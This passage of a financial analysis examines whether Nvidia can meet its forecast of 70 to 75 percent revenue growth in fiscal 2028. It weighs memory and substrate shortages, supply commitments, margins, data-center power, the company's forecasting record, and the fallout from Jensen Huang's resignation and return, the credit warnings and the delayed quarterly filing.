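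More machines may not be enough to increase substrate production. Second Order by TKN's *Semiconductors Stack* (2026), a newsletter on the chip industry, reports that substrate makers worry more about materials than equipment, and identifies glass cloth as the bottleneck. This fine woven cloth keeps a substrate stiff and flat when it heats up. A factory that can't get enough of it will leave new machines idle.

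Three companies make the memory: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of thin memory chips with wires running vertically through the stack. Because it sits beside the processor, it can supply data much faster than ordinary memory. It is also harder to make, because one bad layer can spoil a stack. If each of 12 layers had a 99 percent chance of working, only 89 percent of stacks would work.

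Memory makers can shift production from ordinary memory to stacked memory, but that leaves less ordinary memory for phones and PCs and raises its price. It also solves only part of the problem, because Nvidia's systems need ordinary memory too, for example beside the Vera CPU. A new memory factory typically takes two years or more to build and equip, so one begun in late 2026 would do little for sales in 2027.

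Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn then assemble the boards, cooling and cables into cabinets and test them. If every GPU went into a 72-GPU cabinet, the rough totals above would mean about 71,000 cabinets in fiscal 2027 and 93,000 in fiscal 2028. Doubling GPU sales would take about 142,000 cabinets. That is a large increase for any manufacturer, but assembly needs less specialized equipment than chipmaking. Foxconn and its competitors also have experience, since Vera Rubin is Nvidia's third generation of 72-GPU cabinets. Huang said in August that the first generation had forced Nvidia to reinvent its whole supply chain.

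The cabinets also depend on smaller components. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes agreements in October with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical engines, which turn electrical signals into light to carry data between machines. The added supply is due from 2027 through 2028, so only what arrives early in 2027 can help for most of the year Huang was forecasting.

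### Why memory probably runs out first

Huang declined to rank the shortages in August, and Nvidia has not published how many wafers, packages or memory stacks it has reserved for 2027. The best evidence suggests that memory is the worst shortage. It was the only component Kress discussed at length in August, when she described "extreme pricing conditions" and said prices would rise further in 2027. Memory also accounts for most of that summer's jump in supply commitments.

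High memory prices alone don't prove that memory limits the number of GPUs. Nvidia can afford to outbid phone makers, so it might still get enough. TSMC might keep its prices fairly steady and ration wafers instead, in which case a shortage there would barely raise Nvidia's costs.

The timing of Nvidia's agreements is a little more informative. Nvidia made its largest memory commitments by late July and announced most of its substrate, packaging and testing agreements in October and November. It may have secured the scarcest part first and then the next scarcest. Memory therefore seems the most likely limit on sales in 2027, with substrates and packaging close behind. Extra memory would raise sales only until substrates or packaging ran short.

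Suppliers can also get more from the factories they already have. Huang expected them to improve their yields, the share of parts that work. If a manufacturer raised its yield from 80 to 88 percent, it would have 10 percent more good parts without buying another machine. Yields on new processes often rise during the first year or two, so Rubin has more room to improve than Blackwell.

### What $390 billion of supply commitments buys

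Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July, according to Manufacturing Dive, and reached $390 billion on 25 October. They more than tripled in six months, while quarterly revenue grew 42 percent.

Most of the first increase was for memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* reports that Nvidia committed to buy up to $160 billion of memory, partly under a supply agreement with SK Hynix. That equals the entire increase from April to July, so it is probably an upper limit on the amount for memory. 권 and 황 (2026), in *엔비디아 "내년 매출 70% 성장"…메모리 병목에도 AI 수요 자신[컨콜종합]*, report only that most of the increase was for several years' supply of memory. Together, the two accounts suggest that memory made up $80 billion to $160 billion of the increase.

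It is less clear what Nvidia bought with the next $111 billion. The agreements for substrates and packaging must account for some of it, and memory may account for more. Nvidia's full quarterly report might give a breakdown, but the company had not filed it by 1 December.

A supplier that builds a factory for one customer takes a large risk, because demand may fall before the factory has paid for itself. Memory makers have good reason to be careful, since their industry has repeatedly expanded during shortages and then suffered from low prices. Nvidia's commitments move part of that risk to Nvidia, which in return gets a claim on parts and production capacity that rivals also want. According to Kerravala, Kress said in November that some supply agreements run to the end of the decade.

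In the short run, this money mainly changes who gets the parts. Memory factories that don't exist yet can't produce anything in 2027. But Nvidia's sales can grow faster than total production if it takes a larger share of existing output, leaving fewer parts for AMD, designers of custom chips, and makers of phones and PCs.

The increase from $119 billion to $390 billion also overstates growth in the number of parts, because some of it reflects higher prices and longer contracts. If memory prices double, for example, Nvidia must commit twice as much money for the same quantity.

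It is more useful to compare the commitments with Nvidia's costs. At the forecast gross margin of 72 to 73 percent, revenue of $741 billion in fiscal 2028 would mean costs of $200 billion to $207 billion. The $390 billion in commitments equals nearly two years of costs at that rate, but Kress said in August that the largest parts fell within the first three years. Spread evenly over those three years, the commitments would come to $130 billion a year, less than two-thirds of what Nvidia needs for 75 percent growth.

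Nvidia must therefore be receiving more than half of these supplies early, or it still has to order a good deal for fiscal 2028. The comparison is rough, because Nvidia's costs include items outside the commitments and it already held $32 billion of inventory in July. Kress said the commitments were essential to Vera Rubin production in 2026 and throughout 2027. They make a forecast of 70 or 75 percent growth more believable, but they don't show that Nvidia has enough parts to sell twice as many chips.

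#### What the commitments could cost

If demand fell, Nvidia might have to accept parts it couldn't use or pay for capacity it didn't need. It has far more money at stake now than in spring 2025, when it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase obligations after the US government restricted exports of its H20 processor to China.

If customers cut their orders so much that fiscal 2028 revenue stayed at $424 billion, the worst case in the earlier table, Nvidia would need about $117 billion of parts and manufacturing instead of $204 billion. Up to $87 billion would go unused that year. If Nvidia had committed to buy all of that unused supply and lost half its value, the loss would be about $43 billion, or two-thirds of its net income in the October quarter.

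The actual loss would depend on how far suppliers let Nvidia cancel, delay or resell its orders. Nvidia could use some parts a year later, but parts made for one generation of chips may not fit the next. Kerravala notes that Vera Rubin Ultra is due in 2027 and its successor, Feynman, in 2028. If Nvidia's contracts fix memory prices near their peak, it would keep paying those prices after the market price fell. Nvidia could afford such a loss, though it might come in the same year as losses on its guarantees for customers.

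### What the shortage does to profit

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the October quarter, above the 74 percent it had forecast. A more profitable mix of products helped, according to 财联社. Kress kept her forecast of 71 to 72 percent for the January quarter and still expects 72 to 73 percent in fiscal 2028.

Nvidia's direct costs would therefore rise from about $25 per $100 of sales in October to $28 or $29 in January. Its total direct costs would rise from about $29 billion to between $36 billion and $38 billion, an increase of at least 25 percent, while revenue would grow by 12 percent. Kress attributed the rise in memory prices to the same AI boom that drives Nvidia's sales.

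The price increases due at the start of fiscal 2028 should recover some of this. Bill Birmingham estimates that Nvidia will raise prices by 15 percent, though that may not apply to every order. If it did, and Nvidia's costs per system stayed the same, its gross margin would return to about 75 percent. Kress forecast only 72 to 73 percent, which would imply that costs per system will rise by roughly another 11 percent. That fits her warning that memory would become still more expensive.

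The partial recovery therefore comes mostly from Nvidia passing costs on to customers, and doesn't require memory to become cheaper or more plentiful. Even with the higher prices, Nvidia would make $15 billion to $22 billion less gross profit on revenue of $741 billion than at a 75 percent margin.

Higher prices also reduce the number of parts Nvidia needs to meet its revenue forecast, though they don't help it sell twice as many chips. If 15 percent higher prices applied to all its sales, revenue growth of 75 percent would require only about 52 percent more equipment. Some of that equipment would be CPUs and networking gear, so the number of GPUs could grow even less.

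### Whether supply can grow by 70, 75 or 100 percent

With the higher forecast in November, Nvidia's expected revenue for fiscal 2028 rose by about $70 billion in under three months, taking into account the larger fiscal 2027 base. Suppliers evidently found more capacity than Nvidia had counted on, though some of the extra revenue may come from selling more expensive systems.

Doubling revenue would take another $106 billion, and Nvidia has only until about the summer of 2027 to find it. TSMC must start making a GPU by then for it to be sold by January 2028, because processing a wafer takes several months and other companies need more time to package, assemble and test the chips.

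Even the formal guidance is demanding. At the forecast pace, the January quarter would bring in about $121 billion without its extra week. From there, revenue would have to grow by 18 percent in every quarter of fiscal 2028 to reach $741 billion for the year, and by 24 percent a quarter for annual revenue to double. Nvidia's revenue grew by 18 percent in the July quarter and 20 percent in the October quarter, but its January forecast implies growth of only about 4 percent without the extra week.

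So 75 percent growth requires suppliers to keep up roughly their recent pace for a whole year, starting from a much higher level. With that growth, Nvidia would take in about $233 billion in the last quarter of fiscal 2028, nearly twice its revenue in the January 2027 quarter, adjusted to an ordinary quarter's length. For full-year revenue to double, Nvidia would need about $284 billion in the last quarter of fiscal 2028.

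The substrate target allows a rough check on the number of GPUs. The table below assumes that substrate capacity grows by 36 percent in the first year, that the supply of other parts keeps up, and that each GPU needs as much substrate capacity as before. The GPU numbers come from the middle case above.

| Outcome in fiscal 2028 | Growth in GPU sales needed | Share of those GPUs that the substrates could supply |
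|---|---|---|
| Revenue grows by 70% | 29% | All |
| Revenue grows by 75% | 32% | All |
| Revenue doubles | 51% | About 90% |
| GPU sales double | 100% | About 68% |

These results support Nvidia's guidance, but suppliers would have little spare capacity. If Vera Rubin brings in $30 billion per gigawatt instead of $40 billion, 75 percent growth would take 57 percent more GPUs, and substrate supply would fall short. Larger packages, or more CPUs and networking chips, would also use up capacity faster. But suppliers might complete most of their expansion in the first year, and the agreements announced in November may add to the original target.

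For GPU sales to double, suppliers would have to deliver two-thirds of a three-year substrate expansion in the first year, along with comparable increases in memory and packaging. They could do that only if Nvidia has secured much more near-term capacity than its announcements suggest. Doubling revenue is more plausible, because higher prices and more expensive systems would provide part of the growth. Growth of 70 percent looks well supported, and 75 percent looks achievable if memory suppliers deliver on time.

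### Chips delivered and chips switched on

Nvidia generally counts a sale when it delivers the equipment, not when the customer turns it on. A GPU in a warehouse therefore adds as much to Nvidia's revenue as one in use, even though it can't compute anything until it is installed in a data center with power and cooling.

On the rough estimates above, the equipment Nvidia sells in fiscal 2027 needs about 14 gigawatts of power. If revenue grows 75 percent, in line with Nvidia's guidance, the equipment it sells in fiscal 2028 would need about 19 gigawatts. It would need about 22 gigawatts if revenue doubled, and about 29 if the number of GPUs doubled. The extra power needed for twice as many GPUs, compared with Nvidia's guidance, is the output of about ten large nuclear reactors.

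Sites often take two or three years to prepare, so customers can't do much in 2027 to add sites they hadn't started by 2025. Many of the largest planned sites, such as OpenAI's Ohio campus, will also come too late to help.

A shortage of power would affect Nvidia's sales mainly through its customers' orders. Nvidia gives priority to customers whose sites are ready, so it can send GPUs elsewhere if one site falls behind schedule. This protects its revenue as long as enough other sites have power. If delays became widespread, customers would have little reason to accept expensive equipment that was losing value in storage. 财联社's account of the November call indicates that Nvidia considered data center readiness in making its 75 percent forecast, along with demand and customers' ability to raise money.

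Nvidia is trying to make sites available sooner. It sells a modular data-center design, DSX POD, meant to shorten construction. It also says its financial support for customers will focus on land, power and buildings. Its own agreements to rent cloud computing and lease data centers reached $102 billion by 25 October, according to EconoTimes.

Even if all goes well, computing power in use will grow later than sales. If revenue grew 18 percent each quarter, Nvidia would deliver nearly a third of its fiscal 2028 equipment, by revenue, in the last three months of the year. If sites needed another three months to get that equipment running, none of it would be in use until fiscal 2029.

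Customers could avoid part of the wait by replacing old GPUs with Vera Rubin in the same buildings. The new systems produce far more tokens per megawatt, so a company short of electricity has a strong reason to upgrade. But new cabinets may need different cooling and wiring, and the companies' own customers are still renewing contracts for Hopper GPUs at higher prices. As long as old GPUs earn that much, most new ones will need additional power.

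## Nvidia's record as a forecaster and who stands behind this forecast now

Nvidia bases its forecast for 2027 on orders and supply contracts that outsiders can't see, so its earlier forecasts help show how far to trust this one. CFO Dive reported that Nvidia had never forecast a full year before August, so few of those forecasts cover a period this long. The closest precedents are two totals Huang gave for sales over several years.

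### The forecasts of $500 billion and $1 trillion

In autumn 2025 Huang said that Nvidia could see $500 billion of sales of Blackwell and Rubin systems from January 2025 through the end of 2026. Nvidia had already made some of those sales when he spoke. In March 2026 he raised the total to at least $1 trillion and extended the period by a year, to the end of 2027.

Both totals left out some Nvidia products, such as the older Hopper GPUs and chips for games consoles. Nvidia doesn't publish revenue for Blackwell and Rubin alone, so the table uses all data-center revenue, which is somewhat higher. The table also includes the networking equipment Nvidia sells with its GPUs, on the assumption that Huang counted it too.

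| Forecast | Period | Data-center revenue by 25 October 2026 | Likely total at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion (autumn 2025) | 2025 and 2026 | About $465 billion | About $585 billion |
| At least $1 trillion (March 2026) | 2025 to 2027 | About $465 billion | About $1.27 trillion |

The first forecast will almost certainly come true. Data centers supplied about nine-tenths of Nvidia's revenue in late 2025, which suggests data center revenue of about $194 billion for fiscal 2026, and fiscal 2027 should add about $390 billion. The forecast would fail only if more than $85 billion of that total came from products Huang had left out. The only large one is Hopper, which Blackwell was already replacing in 2025.

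When Huang gave the figure, Nvidia had already taken in roughly $133 billion from data centers since January 2025. That left about $367 billion for the next five quarters, and Nvidia is on course for about $450 billion. Some of the early revenue came from Hopper, so the true margin is smaller. Nvidia will probably beat his forecast for those five quarters by 15 to 25 percent.

That is good evidence for the optimists. The 2025 forecast extended about 15 months ahead, and the August 2026 one about 17. To double its revenue in fiscal 2028, Nvidia would have to beat its current guidance by 14 percent, slightly less than it seems to have managed last time. In the middle case above, it would have to beat the guidance by about 50 percent to double the number of GPUs, far more than anything in its recent record.

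The $500 billion forecast counted business that Nvidia could already see, and it could grow whenever another customer placed an order. The guidance for fiscal 2028 is limited by supply, though, so more orders alone won't raise it.

Nobody can judge the $1 trillion forecast until early 2028, but it already looks low. It leaves about $415 billion for data-center sales in fiscal 2028, barely more than Nvidia expects for fiscal 2027. In August Rasgon estimated that the new guidance was roughly $200 billion above the old total, and with November's figures the gap is about $270 billion. Huang did say "at least", and his long-range totals have so far turned out to be minimums.

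### Quarterly guidance

Nvidia has also beaten its forecasts for single quarters. It forecast revenue of $65.0 billion for the quarter that ended in January 2026 and took in about $68.1 billion. The second figure follows from a calculation by Martin (2026), in *Nvidia Boosts Next Year’s Revenue Forecast As Board Rules Out Huang’s Return*, that the $130 billion Nvidia now expects for the quarter ending in January 2027 would be 90.9 percent more than a year before.

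| Quarter ending | Guidance | Top of the range | Result | Result compared with the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $65.0 billion, plus or minus 2% | $66.3 billion | $68.1 billion | 4.8% higher |
| October 2026 | $108.0 billion, plus or minus 2% | $110.2 billion | $115.8 billion | 7.2% higher |
| January 2027 | $130.0 billion, plus or minus 3% | $133.9 billion | Not yet reported | |

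Both results were above the top of the range. If the range reflected Nvidia's actual uncertainty, results would usually fall inside it and would sometimes be below the midpoint. Nvidia seems to forecast an amount it is nearly sure to reach. Many companies do this because investors punish them for falling short of a forecast.

Analysts allow for Nvidia's habit of beating its guidance. The highest revenue estimate for the January quarter was $138.5 billion, according to Martin's figures, well above Nvidia's guidance range. If Nvidia beat its guidance by the same margins as in the table, its revenue would be $136 billion to $139 billion.

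A better January quarter might not make the fiscal 2028 forecast easier to meet, because it would raise fiscal 2027 revenue to between $430 billion and $433 billion. Growth of 75 percent would then require revenue of $752 billion to $758 billion. If Nvidia still had only enough supply for the $741 billion that its guidance now implies, it would miss the forecast with growth of 71 or 72 percent, despite having sold more in total.

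Quarterly guidance is also much easier than forecasting fiscal 2028. Nvidia issued its October-quarter guidance on 26 August, a month after the quarter began, when its suppliers were already making most of the systems it would ship. The fiscal 2028 forecast depends on systems that suppliers have not started to build, and some customers have not yet raised the money to buy them.

### A record from boom years

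Nvidia made all these forecasts while customers wanted more GPUs than it could supply. In a shortage, sales depend mainly on how many systems suppliers finish, and Nvidia knows a lot about that because it orders the parts. Its record is therefore good evidence that it can estimate its own supply, but investors can learn very little from it about whether Nvidia would notice in time that customers were about to cut their orders.

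An older forecast was less accurate. In August 2022, after demand for its gaming products had dropped, Nvidia announced that quarterly revenue would be about $6.7 billion, 17 percent below the $8.1 billion it had forecast when the quarter was already under way. Nvidia was then a much smaller company that relied heavily on gamers. Data-center customers plan further ahead and sign longer contracts, which should give Nvidia more warning of a drop in demand. But a few of them now account for far more of its sales, and a decision by one hyperscaler or AI lab could matter more than the choices of millions of gamers.

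The modest beats could therefore continue for several more quarters and then end with one large miss. An investor who extrapolated from the last two years would not foresee it.

### What the November results add

Nvidia passed the first real test of its August outlook in the October quarter. Revenue was $7.1 billion above analysts' average estimate, and earnings per share were $2.68, compared with an expected $2.47, Martin reports.

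Vera Rubin's launch was on schedule but not ahead of it. Kress had said in August that it would supply about 20 percent of the quarter's data-center revenue, or about $20 billion under the guidance at the time. According to Martin, it brought in nearly $20 billion, between 18 and 19 percent of a total that was larger than forecast. Almost all the unexpected revenue must therefore have come from Blackwell and other products. Vera Rubin has to provide most of the growth in 2027. Meeting the target in its first quarter of volume shipments is a good sign for that growth, since new systems often start late, but it doesn't suggest that Nvidia has many more Rubin GPUs than planned.

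The extra week inflates the 90.9 percent growth in Nvidia's guidance for the January quarter. Without it, Nvidia would expect revenue of about $121 billion, up 77 percent from a year before, compared with 103 percent growth in the October quarter. Growth is already slowing to about the rate Nvidia forecasts for fiscal 2028, although it would be nearer 90 percent if Nvidia beat its guidance by 5 to 7 percent again. Nvidia also widened its margin of error from 2 to 3 percent. The longer quarter, a new generation of systems and a change of chief executive could each have made the company slightly less certain.

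Kress raised the growth forecast for fiscal 2028 from about 70 to about 75 percent on the same day. She attributed the increase to growing demand and to "additional supply that we are able to provide to our different customers". The additional supply must have accounted for most of the increase, since customers already wanted more than Nvidia could deliver. The November increase supports Huang's statement in August that Nvidia had slightly more supply than it needed for 70 percent growth and would press for more.

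Nvidia had a strong motive to sound confident that day, because it had lost its chief executive less than a week earlier and its shares were falling. That is a reason for some caution about the extra five points. But Kress could have reassured investors by repeating the 70 percent, and raising the figure only to withdraw it later would have done more damage than not raising it.

#### Whether anyone has repeated the chip forecast

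Nobody at Nvidia appears to have repeated the forecast that it will sell twice as many chips. Martin's account of the November call mentions no chip count. Kress also spoke only of revenue on 1 December, when she said that Nvidia's growth plans were "completely still intact" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CFO Colette Kress says growth plans 'completely still intact'*).

Martin's article does mention a doubling, but of revenue rather than the number of chips sold. Like the analysts on the August call, Martin understood Kress to mean that Nvidia could double its revenue if supply were unlimited.

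Nvidia left the chip count out when it updated its outlook in November, so investors have no reason to treat it as part of the company's official forecast. The silence since September doesn't prove that Huang has changed his mind, because executives rarely repeat informal remarks on earnings calls, and he was not on the November one.

### Huang's resignation and return

Huang resigned on 11 November 2026, after a board meeting that night. Nvidia announced his departure the next day without giving a reason and made Kress interim chief executive. It also appointed Harvey Jones, a technology executive and investor, as the first chair of its board. Jones later told analysts that Huang had stepped down after personal conduct came to light that did not meet Nvidia's own code.

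The board's independent directors have been investigating since 8 November whether Huang's ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, broke US law or Nvidia's policies, according to *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026). They have announced no findings.

On 17 November Jones said that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang. Six days later Nvidia announced that he was back as president, chief executive and director. The board had voted unanimously for his return. It said it was satisfied with his candor and, after hearing from senior US government officials, confident that his return posed no risk to national security. Kress went back to being finance chief only. The board's investigation continues.

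Huang, who made the chip forecast, runs Nvidia again, but Kress has been defending the company's outlook. She announced the 70 percent revenue forecast in August with Huang beside her, raised it in November while he was gone, and reaffirmed it in December after he came back. Nvidia stood by the forecast through two changes of chief executive in two weeks, which suggests that it is based on order books and supply contracts and does not depend on Huang's optimism.

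#### How much the business depends on Huang

Vivek Arya of Bank of America called Huang "irreplaceable" after the resignation, but said Huang had built the foundation of a very strong enterprise, EconoTimes reports. Other analysts argued that Nvidia does not depend on one person, but thought the choice of successor would matter.

They are probably right about sales in 2027. Customers have already chosen most of the sites, Nvidia has signed agreements for many of the parts, and Rubin is in production. A hyperscaler that needs GPUs by next summer can't easily redesign its data center just because Nvidia has a new boss. Some resellers of Nvidia's systems told Martin's publication, CRN, that a few customers felt uneasy about the affair. Other resellers were telling customers not to worry, and the technology chief of one expected no immediate drop in distribution or supply. Kress's statement that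 customers, suppliers and partners were all "100 percent behind us" is weak evidence, because any interim chief executive would say that.

Huang's role could matter more after 2027. The credit-rating agency Moody's noted in November that Nvidia's growth strategy relies on its many relationships across the AI industry, and that a new leader might change its business and financial plans. Nvidia's investments in AI labs, its guarantees for data centers and its long supply agreements all depend on other companies trusting its intentions for many years. Huang founded the company and has led it for 33 years, and a successor would have to earn that trust again.

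### The fall in the shares and the credit warnings

Nvidia's shares fell by more than 36 percent in the month to 17 November, according to Oreskovic, so they would have to rise by 56 percent to recover that loss. The shares gained more than 4 percent in after-hours trading after Nvidia published its results that afternoon, Martin reports.

It is hard to say how much of the fall had to do with Huang. The board announced its investigation only on 8 November, more than halfway through the month, and investors had already been selling neocloud shares in October over worries about debt. Nvidia had not lowered its own forecasts, so investors must have become less willing to pay for its future profits or less confident that it would earn them.

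A low share price doesn't directly reduce the number of chips Nvidia can sell. The company pays its suppliers out of the cash it earns, and in the October quarter it still had enough to return $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and buybacks. The larger danger is that investors also lose confidence in its customers. Neoclouds and AI labs need to raise money to buy GPUs, and investors who have just lost a third of their money on Nvidia may be less eager to provide it.

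The rating agencies were calmer than shareholders. On 18 November Moody's lowered Nvidia's outlook from positive to stable but kept its rating at Aa1, the second highest, 财联社 reports. Moody's cited the resignation and the lack of a formal succession plan but still considered Nvidia's market position and finances extremely strong. The new outlook meant only that an upgrade had become unlikely in the next 12 to 18 months.

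S&P Global Ratings, another agency, went further after Huang's return and warned that it might lower Nvidia's AA rating within 90 days, most likely by one notch, according to *S&P Puts Nvidia's Credit Rating on Downgrade Watch* (Faisal, 2026). S&P was concerned about Nvidia's heavy reliance on Huang and about directors who had served so long that they might no longer be independent. Moody's kept its outlook at stable, according to *“경영진 감독 부실” 칼 빼 든 S&P... 엔비디아, 신용등급 강등 ‘초읽기’* (김, 2026).

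A downgrade would matter to the forecast because lenders rely on Nvidia's credit when it guarantees a customer's payments. But a one-notch downgrade would hardly change how much SB Energy or a neocloud could borrow, because Nvidia's rating would still be far above the level at which lenders start to worry.

However, at least some debt traders saw Huang's ambitions as a risk to lenders, even though those ambitions also help Nvidia sell more chips. On 18 November, insuring $10 million of Nvidia's debt cost about $121,000 a year, nearly 50% more than in the summer, after the first reports of a guarantee for OpenAI's data center. The price had fallen by about $20,000 in the week Huang resigned, because traders thought Nvidia would borrow less without him.

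### The missing quarterly report

US companies must file a detailed quarterly report, called a 10-Q, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. Nvidia usually files it on the day it announces its results. In November it instead published extra financial data and promised the report in the coming weeks. footnoted*'s *Nvidia breaks its cycle…* (2026) predicted that the company would use the time to revise its description of its risks, and cited a Wall Street Journal report of an SEC investigation.

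On 1 December Kress said that Nvidia still expected to file its quarterly report on time, but three days later the company told the SEC that it could not. Nvidia had not missed a quarterly deadline since 2006, and its shares fell 7.8 percent that day, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026). *Nvidia misses SEC filing deadline* (Combs, 2026) reports that the company said Huang's testimony to Congress that week had contributed to the delay. Nvidia planned to file within a five-day extension but had not done so by 6 December.

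Nvidia blamed "material weaknesses" in its financial controls, meaning flaws serious enough that a significant error in the accounts might go unnoticed. It said that senior managers had failed to set the right tone and had not reported their relationships as company policy requires. It added that investors should no longer rely on its earlier assurances about its controls, or on the opinion of its auditor, PwC, that those controls were sound.

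This only slightly weakens the October quarter as a test of Nvidia's forecasting. The company knows of no misstatement in its earlier accounts and has announced no corrections to them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (2026). The failures Nvidia has described concern what executives disclosed about themselves and don't suggest that it counted sales it hadn't made. Revenue would have to be overstated by more than $5 billion for the quarter's result to fall within the August forecast range.

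The delay is a bigger problem for anyone trying to check the outlook for fiscal 2028, because the full report should contain details of supply commitments, guarantees and large customers that the November documents summarized or left out. It should also show whether Nvidia's lawyers see new risks to its sales.

### Chips that reached China

The investigations could affect sales most directly through export controls. Dina reports that the board's inquiry now also covers possible breaches of those rules. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled GPUs into China, according to Martin. Huang told the Senate in December that computers with Nvidia's chips were reaching China, but that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted any there.

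Nvidia's guidance excludes data-center computing sales to China, but it can't exclude chips that a buyer elsewhere secretly passes on there, because Nvidia would count those as sales to the buyer's country. Billing records don't reliably show where chips go. EconoTimes reports that customers billed through Singapore accounted for 18 percent of revenue in fiscal 2025, while Nvidia shipped less than 2 percent of its products there. The difference is not evidence of smuggling, because companies often have legitimate reasons to pay from one country and take delivery in another.

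EconoTimes reports that Nvidia's internal records list about $13.3 billion in hardware and related transactions linked to Megaspeed for 2024 and 2025. The records don't show whether all the transactions went ahead or whether any exports broke the rules. Even if they were all completed sales, the total would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the two fiscal years that roughly match that period. During a shortage, Nvidia could sell the same GPUs to other customers.

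New rules could affect more of Nvidia's business than one customer's case. Moody's warned that the US Commerce Department had proposed closer scrutiny of foreign companies that use advanced chips remotely through the cloud, and might also tighten limits on chip exports. Such rules could reduce orders from data centers outside China that serve Chinese customers. Kress said on 1 December that demand still exceeded supply despite new export controls. If she is right, stricter rules would reduce Nvidia's sales and threaten the 75 percent only if they removed more demand than Nvidia is already unable to meet.
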